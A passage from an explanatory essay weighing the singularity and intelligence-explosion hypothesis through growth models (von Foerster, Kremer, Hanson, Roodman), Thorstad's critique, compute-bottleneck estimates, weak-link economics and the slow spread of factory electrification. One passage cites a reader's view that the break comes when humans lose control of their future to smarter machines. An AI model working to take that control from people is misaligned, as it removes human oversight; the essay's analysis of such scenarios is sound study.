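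The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), and the paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. But the curve was serious, and it forecast population well for three decades. The table compares it with United Nations estimates.

| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
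|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

World population was ahead of the forecast in both 1975 and 1990. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to its predicted doomsday. The forecast failed because its formula requires the growth rate to keep climbing, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.8 percent in 2000 and 10 percent by 2017. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. Statistics Times's *World population* (2026), which uses UN figures, gives a growth rate of 0.83 percent for 2026 and a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July.

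The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100 (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). This forecast, which the UN Population Division still lists as its flagship projection, is lower than the 11 billion that Thorstad took from the 2019 edition. Some demographic models give even lower figures. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026).

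Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a little unfair. The 1960 paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would hold families to just above two children, and the complexity scientist Luis Rocha argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected the world to reach the date. World fertility has since fallen to about 2.2 children per woman or fewer, by Fernández-Villaverde's estimate, mostly without any such mechanism. Ord recommends treating a singularity in a model as physicists do, as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that point, which in this case happened some sixty years early.

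### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster, but they had little to say about why. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Every person has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone else can copy the invention. A population twice as large should therefore improve its technology at twice the percentage rate:

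(dA/dt) / A = gN,

where A is the level of technology, N is the population and g is a constant. Better technology in turn supports more people. Kremer assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history the population rose until incomes were back at subsistence. The percentage growth of N is then a fixed multiple of the percentage growth of A, and putting the two relations together gives

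dN/dt = cN²,

where c is another constant. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, almost exactly the curve of 1960. Estimates of population over the last million years fit it fairly well: as Ord summarises the result, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time.

Many explanations could fit a single curve, so Kremer looked for places with separate histories. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa. If ideas come from people, the regions that began with the most people should have advanced furthest. Around 1500, as Europeans began to reconnect these regions, Eurasia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer's model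 implies this ranking, but with so few cases the ranking also fits other theories, such as the view that Eurasia had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

The fuller version of Kremer's model can also account for the end of the population explosion. In it, extra income raises population growth in poor societies and lowers it in rich ones. Once technology grows faster than population, incomes rise, families shrink and N levels off. With N constant, the first equation gives ordinary exponential growth in technology.

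The blogger Scott Alexander applied this argument to AI in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He argued that history had been heading towards a singularity because more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. In his view, this loop broke when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more people. AI might restore it, since money can buy digital researchers. In Kremer's equation, machine labour that grows with A would replace N.

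Alexander's argument preserves the mechanism but weakens the historical curve as a basis for forecasting. The curve had held for two thousand years through every change of empire, religion and technique, so a forecaster could extend it without knowing exactly what drove it. That is no longer possible, because the curve broke in the 1960s. A proponent who says AI will put the world back on the curve has to show that AI can do research and that the returns will be large enough, and those are the same uncertain quantities that appear in the growth equations for AI.

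### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that a few exponentials, one for each mode, could reproduce estimates of world output covering two million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
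|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The industrial doubling time looks too short, since the world economy now takes about twenty years to double. But in Hanson's fit, the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry and has not yet reached the full industrial growth rate. He also found that the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming, because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming had replaced foraging.

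If a third transition brought a jump of the same size, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. This result depends a good deal on the starting point. With the observed doubling time of twenty years instead of 6.3, the jump from farming to industry shrinks to a factor of 45, and the next doubling time would be between one month and a little over five months. Both results are far faster than ordinary economic forecasts. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites an optimistic McKinsey projection in which AI raises productivity growth to as much as 4 percent a year, which means a doubling in about two decades.

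Hanson estimated the date of the next transition from how much output had grown rather than how many years had passed. During each earlier growth mode, output rose by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode began. It has risen more than a hundredfold since 1820, so one or two further doublings would bring the industrial mode to a similar total. Two transitions are very little evidence for a rule, and Hanson himself thought the pattern only "weakly" suggested that a new mode might appear within a century.

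Hanson suggests a possible cause for the next acceleration. Factories can produce machines quickly, but raising and educating a worker takes two decades, so the supply of people limits growth in an industrial economy. Machines that could do all human work would remove this limit, because the labour force could then grow as fast as factories could build them. Hanson expected these machines to be software copies of human brains, but the argument applies equally to any AI that can replace workers in every job, even if it is no more intelligent than people.

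### Roodman's random paths

Plagues, wars and fortunate inventions push economic growth off any smooth curve, and a forecaster who ignores them will be too confident about the date of a singularity. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, includes such chance events in its model. The growth rate tends to rise with the size of the world economy, as in a hyperbola, but random shocks constantly raise or lower it. The effects of these shocks last and compound, because a lucky century leaves a larger economy, which then tends to grow faster.

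Roodman fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and ran it forward many times. Output became infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and within a few decades of that year in most of the others. The agreement with Kurzweil's 2045 is coincidental in that Roodman used no data on computers and made no assumption about AI.

The random model also let him ask how surprising each period of history was, given everything before it. Growth after the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth in recent decades was slower, but neither departure was large enough for him to reject the model. He did not believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the model was missing something, such as the natural resources that growth uses up. When he added resources, some paths ended in collapse. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than a few generations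 of steady growth have made it appear, and that it might someday explode or crash. He thought AI was the most plausible route to an explosion.

### Guesswork about the distant past

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He objected first to the data. Most figures for world population and output before about 1500 are informed guesses. Some are interpolations between other guesses, so a smooth curve through them may partly reflect how historians filled the gaps.

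The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1. Later estimates range from about 170 million to more than 300 million, so the close fit depended on which estimates von Foerster's group had found. Estimates of growth rates are even less reliable than estimates of population. If the world had about 450 million people in 1500, a starting population of 170 million implies average growth of 0.065 percent a year, while 300 million implies 0.027 percent. Hyperbolic growth requires the rate to rise steadily through those fifteen centuries, but uncertainty about the starting population alone can more than double the estimated average rate.

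Garfinkel thought the evidence equally compatible with a few separate jumps. On this view, growth rose when people took up farming, stayed low and uneven for thousands of years, and rose again with industry. Each jump had its own causes. Proposed causes of the Industrial Revolution include coal, science, trade and political institutions, and Kremer's loop does not depend on any of them. If the particular causes matter, the rises in growth with farming and industry were two unusual events with no law linking them. Garfinkel concluded that history gives little reason to expect AI to have a similar effect, without ruling it out, and that the case for such an effect has to rest on AI itself.

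Kremer's comparison of isolated regions partly answers the complaint about data, since it relies on which region was ahead in 1500 and not on ancient growth rates. Tom Davidson defended extrapolations like Roodman's more directly in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He found that giving the ancient figures less weight delayed the predicted explosion in growth by decades but did not remove it. He also granted that the trend alone was weak evidence, and he relied on it mainly because growth theory offers an independent reason to expect acceleration once machines can replace workers.

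### S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that change has accelerated but denies that it will continue to. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve and that exponential growth is only the early part of that curve. Thorstad cites his warning that anyone who extrapolates from past acceleration is likely to miss the point at which growth flattens.

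Modis had tried to locate that point ten years earlier. He gathered thirteen lists of the most important milestones since the Big Bang, used the gaps between them to measure how fast complexity was growing, and compared an exponential with a logistic curve. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used the same kind of lists, with Modis among his sources, to argue that the acceleration would never end.

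Kurzweil had already accounted for this objection in his law, which holds that each technology follows an S-curve. Vacuum tubes improved slowly, then quickly, and then hardly at all, but by then transistors had begun their own curve, and the chain of S-curves kept rising. Modis answered that such a chain is itself part of a larger S-curve. Both claims can fit the same data for a long time, so the dispute is about the height of the ceiling, which can't be determined from a chart of old computers or a list of milestones. Modis's own estimate is hard to take at face value because it relies on thirteen people's opinions of what mattered in history, yet implies that the universe is about halfway through its life.

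### What each reading implies for the next revolution

Each interpretation of the past leads to a different forecast of the form that the next revolution would take.

| Reading of history | Growth beforehand | The revolution itself | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential (Kurzweil) | Rises smoothly for decades | No break in the curve, but change becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow | 2045 |
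| Hyperbola with chance (Roodman) | Tends to rise, with long lucky and unlucky spells | Explosive growth until resources or some other limit intervenes | Median 2047 |
| Growth modes (Hanson) | Steady | A jump to a new steady pace, with doublings in weeks or months | Probably within a century of 2000 |
| Separate jumps (Garfinkel) | Steady or uneven | Size and speed depend on the particular technology | None |
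| One large S-curve (Modis) | Already at its peak | Major changes come further and further apart | Slowdown from about now |

The forecasts differ most in how much warning people would get. On Kurzweil's reading, growth should already be speeding up, but *Halfway to the Singularity* calculates that productivity in the United States rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 and by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. Roodman can attribute a slow half-century to bad luck, though every further slow decade would make his model less credible. The slowdown doesn't count against Hanson's forecast, because a farming economy that had doubled every nine centuries gave little sign that it would soon double every few decades. But his forecast is difficult to check, because he expects steady growth right up to the change, as would anyone who expected no change.

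## The argument that progress would slow before any explosion

Modis expected growth to level off because growth in nature usually does, while Thorstad gives reasons specific to AI research. Earlier critics had often denied that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines would soon have it. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the idea makes sense and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that proponents expect afterwards. His five reasons are that proponents carry a heavy burden of proof, that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks hold up the whole process, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. He claims that proponents have yet to overcome these objections, not that an explosion is impossible.

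### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone examines the specific evidence for it. He considers the singularity hypothesis extraordinary because it requires very fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude. Its proponents therefore need strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible would not be nearly enough.

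How improbable a forecast looks at the outset depends on what one compares it with. In the comments on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader cited Roodman's finding that world output has tended to grow hyperbolically, and argued that further acceleration would continue this pattern and that a large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it. This argument depends on the figures for ancient times that Garfinkel considered guesswork.

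Computing offers a better precedent. By Thorstad's own count, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. This field has sustained exponential growth through seven orders of magnitude at least once, although in a component of computers and not in their intelligence.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, and later catches take increasingly long. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

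Thorstad's example from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. The paper found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry kept devoting more people and money to it. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

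Proponents accept this effect, which β represents in the growth equation, and Thorstad acknowledges that Davidson and Roodman include it in their models. Proponents dispute only whether it outweighs the machine labour that each advance adds.

The semiconductor figures show how this could work out. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. Now suppose, as in Solomonoff's model, that machines do the research and that every doubling of chip performance doubles the labour they supply. Each doubling then needs 1.14 times as much work as the last, but has twice the labour, so it takes 57 percent as long. If the first takes two years, all of them together take

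2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + 0.37 + … ≈ 4.7 years,

compared with 4 years when ideas do not become harder to find at all. This calculation flatters the proponents, because it leaves out duplicated effort, the capital that chipmakers need and the years it takes to build a factory. Still, it shows that the eighteenfold fall is a mild case of diminishing returns once one spreads it over twenty-one doublings. Thorstad warns that even a small rate becomes very large over many cycles, and he is right: at 14 percent a time, the hundredth doubling needs about 430,000 times as much research as the first. But in this model the labour has by then doubled 99 times.

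The returns to research on AI software are much less certain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, measures them by the ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for software progress alone to become explosive. It describes work by Ege Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed study. For linear programming, a long-studied family of optimisation problems, their 90 percent interval for the ratio is 0.82 to 2.42, according to a corrected figure from the discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), *Rebooting the Singularity*. The interval is therefore consistent with both fading and explosive growth.

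### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which nine go on programming and analysis and one on waiting for an experiment to run. If AI reduced the nine months to nothing, the project would still take one month, so it could never go more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

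1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at nine tenths, a tenfold improvement in that part makes the whole 5.3 times faster, a hundredfold improvement makes it 9.2 times faster, and an infinite one makes it 10 times faster.

Thorstad expects some parts of AI research to be hard to speed up. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and may already be close to the best possible versions of some of them. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can make thousands of times more productive overnight. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, adds that checking whether each change is an improvement takes more and more resources.

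Amdahl's law holds for a fixed division of the work. If AI later cut the slow part from a tenth of the original time to a hundredth, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Researchers can also reorganise a project to rely less on the slow part, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run. A tenfold acceleration would be dramatic, but it would not be an explosion, because progress would then stay at ten times the old pace instead of continuing to speed up.

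### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did so in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), in which machines gradually take over tasks in the production of goods and ideas. Charles Jones, who also devised the growth equation of 1995, has since developed the approach under the name "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of many tasks in one formula:

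Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when the outputs of all tasks but one become infinite.

When σ is one half, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is Amdahl's law again. If ten tasks each produce 10 units, Y is 1. If machines then multiply the output of nine of them by a hundred, Y rises to about 9.2. Because those nine tasks have become so cheap, the tenth task's share of all costs rises from a tenth to 92 percent.

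Jones discussed AI as a help in making both goods and ideas in his 2025 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he explains weak links with the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He also calculates that software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

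Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after that year. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little, because the tasks people still did would have limited output. Automating new tasks raised growth because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do.

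They then simulated future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly, to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

Critics of the singularity hypothesis can cite the slow acceleration, but growth accelerates in both scenarios, and one ends in a finite-time singularity. Weak links delay the explosion in this model until machines take over the last human tasks. A proponent who expects AI to do every kind of work by the 2030s would therefore change the model's inputs and get an earlier date. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, does roughly this, expecting earlier automation and predicting growth of at least 30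 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI Optimists Talk Past Each Other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Economic growth is also an imperfect measure of the danger from AI. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten the harm, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system while most of the economy still depended on human labor.

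### Whether computing power limits AI research

A software laboratory has fewer kinds of task than an economy, so weak links might matter less there. Its most likely bottleneck is the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. They also worked out when better algorithms alone would produce an explosion, assuming that AI systems could do everything human researchers do and that the number of chips stayed fixed. The table gives their conditions in the notation of the growth equation, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.

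| Elasticity σ between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (each can replace the other) | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is larger than β |
| Below 1 (each needs the other) | β is negative, so ideas become easier to find |

If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits how much additional machine researchers can contribute. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find, and if they did, human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so they think whether an explosion is possible depends almost entirely on σ.

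They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, firms should have shifted heavily towards computing, and they did. Each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in computing power per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

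Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value that would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations of firms therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the assumption about experiment size.

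| Data | σ for raw computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing costs calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But in the last row the more optimistic estimate also falls below 1, the value that separates the two outcomes, so the evidence for easy replacement depends on how one prices a chip. The evidence against it also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for spending on research computing. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant throughout the data, and they acknowledge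 that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

Better algorithms might also ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If this requirement fell as quickly as the number of machine researchers rose, labour and experiments would grow together, and an explosion could occur even with a low σ. A laboratory could benefit for as long as it kept testing models of the same ability. If it used the saved computing power for more capable models instead, experiments at the new frontier would need as much computing power as before.

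### Physical limits

Thorstad uses the difficulty of sustaining Moore's law to illustrate how physical limits can slow progress. Engineers have packed transistors so tightly that heat limits how much power a chip can take, and the transistors on the best chips are about ten times as wide as a typical atom. New factories cost billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may find ways around any particular limit, but expects growth to slow while they look.

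Nobody in the debate expects growth to continue forever, so the question is how far machine intelligence would get before it slowed. On a logistic curve with a ceiling at 1,000 times the human level, percentage growth falls from the start, yet the curve still passes 500 times the human level before it flattens. A limit reached only in 2100, or only at a million times human ability, would not help people who lived through the growth before it. Thorstad's examples show that limits exist, but not where they lie for intelligence.

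Thorstad and his critics also disagree about how much growth a singularity requires. A reader of *Summary* asked why acceleration would have to be "sustained", since a few days of it might carry machines past human intelligence. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The reader replied that the break in history comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future, regardless of how growth continues afterwards. If the reader is right, a limit on machine intelligence only moderately above the human level would not prevent a singularity.

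### Intelligence, computing power and the choice of scale

Thorstad argues that even if computing power kept growing exponentially, intelligence would grow more slowly. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. Thorstad finds this hard to believe and asks anyone who believes it to explain what it means.

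Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they appear, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. If a program gains 40 points a year, its rating improves linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 26 percent a year. Thorstad had asked his opponents for a measure that shows exponential improvement, and these odds are one. Ord doubts that either the linear or the exponential description is correct.

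The choice of scale can create or remove a singularity. Ord gives the example of an AI system that goes from completing 99 percent of its tasks correctly to 99.9 percent. Its success rate rises by less than one percentage point, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. If it later reaches 100 percent, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, so a graph of that time shows a singularity while a graph of the success rate does not. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, which disappears when they describe the same object in other terms. He thinks the same could happen with a popular measure from the AI evaluator METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The measure could become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the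 ability to keep learning.

The choice of scale weakens the case for exponential growth in intelligence as much as the case against it. Neither side can settle the matter with a graph of test scores, because scores such as chess ratings do not measure how much faster a more capable system can improve AI, which is what an explosion depends on.

Another reply does not depend on measuring intelligence. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if it makes each copy only slightly more intelligent. Another commenter on *Summary* thought the best arguments for an explosion rely on this fall in the price of research labour. Even if it did not lead to a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person, it could lead to thousands of times as much intellectual work.

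Whether copies add up in this way is disputed. In the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, one of its two authors imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, and they would all be as able as Ava, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less able ones. A critic replied that in a firm staffed entirely by Avas, everyone would have the same blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between people who think differently. The growth equation can represent this objection with a lower λ. The critic also doubted that five copies of a chatbot produce research ideas five times as good as one copy does. This objection is harder to represent, because a model that counts researchers does not measure the quality of their best idea.

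### The evidence offered by Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also examines the case for an explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in their ability to design things led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

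Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have done his work. Restating the argument in terms of design ability does not solve the problem, because Turing's machines could not design anything and Turing's own design ability may have been far above average.

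Both criticisms of the example succeed, but the one about a single stretch of history also limits what Thorstad can conclude from semiconductors. Ord shows that measurements over a finite period can neither establish nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because later returns, high or low, can outweigh everything measured so far. *What Improves, Who Drives It* similarly cautions that gains over a few generations of present AI systems do not show that improvement will keep accelerating.

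Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible but prove little. For example, an AI system could learn from the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. Others, such as the idea that a single missing insight might be enough for an explosion, restate the hope of one without adding evidence. The rest are based on a misreading of history. Bostrom's hyperbolic model uses Moore's law to assume that constant effort doubles capability every 18 months, but the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

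Thorstad's conclusion that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors. Bostrom's formula measures the effort needed for one more unit of capability, and the effort per transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. With this correction, recalcitrance falls roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of Bostrom's I^(−1), which still gives a finite-time singularity if intelligence rises in step with hardware. Thorstad's case against Bostrom's model therefore depends mostly on his claim that intelligence lags behind hardware, which is the claim most sensitive to the choice of scale.

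### Whether defenders have retreated

Thorstad's paper appeared online in 2024. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that people now often respond to it by defending a "weak singularity hypothesis", without acceleration or vastly superhuman machines, and cite nobody for the definition. Until very recently, he said, everybody agreed that the hypothesis meant accelerating growth in intelligence up to a discontinuity in history, typically with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He acknowledged that others had answered him with rival growth models, but said he had met such replies less often.

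The recent paper *What Remains of the Singularity Hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable", but defends the more modest claim that self-improvement could change AI enough to matter for safety within a short time. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to support. But about half of their paper presents empirical evidence and a new mathematical model in favour of the strong version.

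Thorstad's history is less accurate. He acknowledges in his own paper that people have understood the term in various ways, and in a footnote he separates his target from weaker economic claims that he thinks deserve serious consideration. Yudkowsky had distinguished moderate from strong versions in 2007. Good gave no growth rate when he described the intelligence explosion, and there is none in the abstract of Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, which refers only to "ever-greater levels of intelligence". Chalmers also allowed decades for the step to superintelligence. Hyperbolic growth was one of several versions of the hypothesis, and Kurzweil, the most famous proponent of the hypothesis, rejected hyperbolic growth. Thorstad has better support on how far intelligence was supposed to rise, since Chalmers, Loosemore and Goertzel all had in mind machines far beyond human ability.

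Much of Thorstad's criticism also does not apply to the weaker claim. He writes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections grow stronger with each round of improvement, so they are weakest against a brief acceleration that ends somewhat above the human level. In the Into AI Safety interview, he called the weaker hypothesis an entirely different claim that needs a separate discussion. That discussion would have to address how quickly the first few rounds go, which depends on the returns to software research and the supply of computing power for experiments.

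## The argument that the next revolution will spread slowly, like earlier ones

The first rounds of self-improvement, however fast, would take place inside a few AI laboratories. To change how most people live and work, the new technology would also have to spread, a process economists call diffusion. Diffusion has usually taken decades, because people had to rebuild workplaces, learn new skills and rewrite laws before new machines were much use to them. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly too can still think it will improve quickly and eventually transform the economy.

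### Electric motors in American factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered, in *Computer and Dynamo* and a shorter 1990 paper, that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, which generate electric current.

Factories were slow to adopt electric power, even though they could buy it early. Edison began selling it in 1882, and the energy analyst Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, thinks a factory first used it to drive machinery a year later. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machines, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the share at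 just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. The table lists these shares alongside Devine's productivity figures for American manufacturing, indexed to 1879 = 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 American industry was more than halfway through the change from steam to electricity but had gained little productivity from it. Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years before rising by half in the 1920s.

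Most of the benefit of electric motors depended on rebuilding the factory. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. The first owners to buy motors put them where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

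Factory owners later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Factories could do without the shafts only when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Walls no longer had to support shafts, so buildings became lighter. A factory could spread over a single storey, with its machines in the order that materials passed through them, and managers could alter one department without shutting down the others.

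Owners had good reasons to wait. Working steam-driven plants were not worth scrapping, and electricity remained expensive until regional power networks brought prices down during the First World War. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new kind of design one site at a time. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built the new factories in large numbers, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

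Electricity explains only part of this surge, and David and Wright give equal attention to the labour market. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to the general price level. Employers raised their hiring standards, and fewer workers left their jobs. According to the summary of David's 1990 paper, the growth of electric motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. The war and immigration law therefore partly explain the forty-year lag, so forecasters should not treat it as a standard waiting period for new technology.

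### Growth and wages in the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was slower than its name suggests. In 1992, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley restated their estimate that British output grew about 2 percent a year between 1801 and 1831. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier estimated about 3 percent. Because the population was also growing, output per person rose only about half a percent a year, and at that rate it would take almost 140 years to double.

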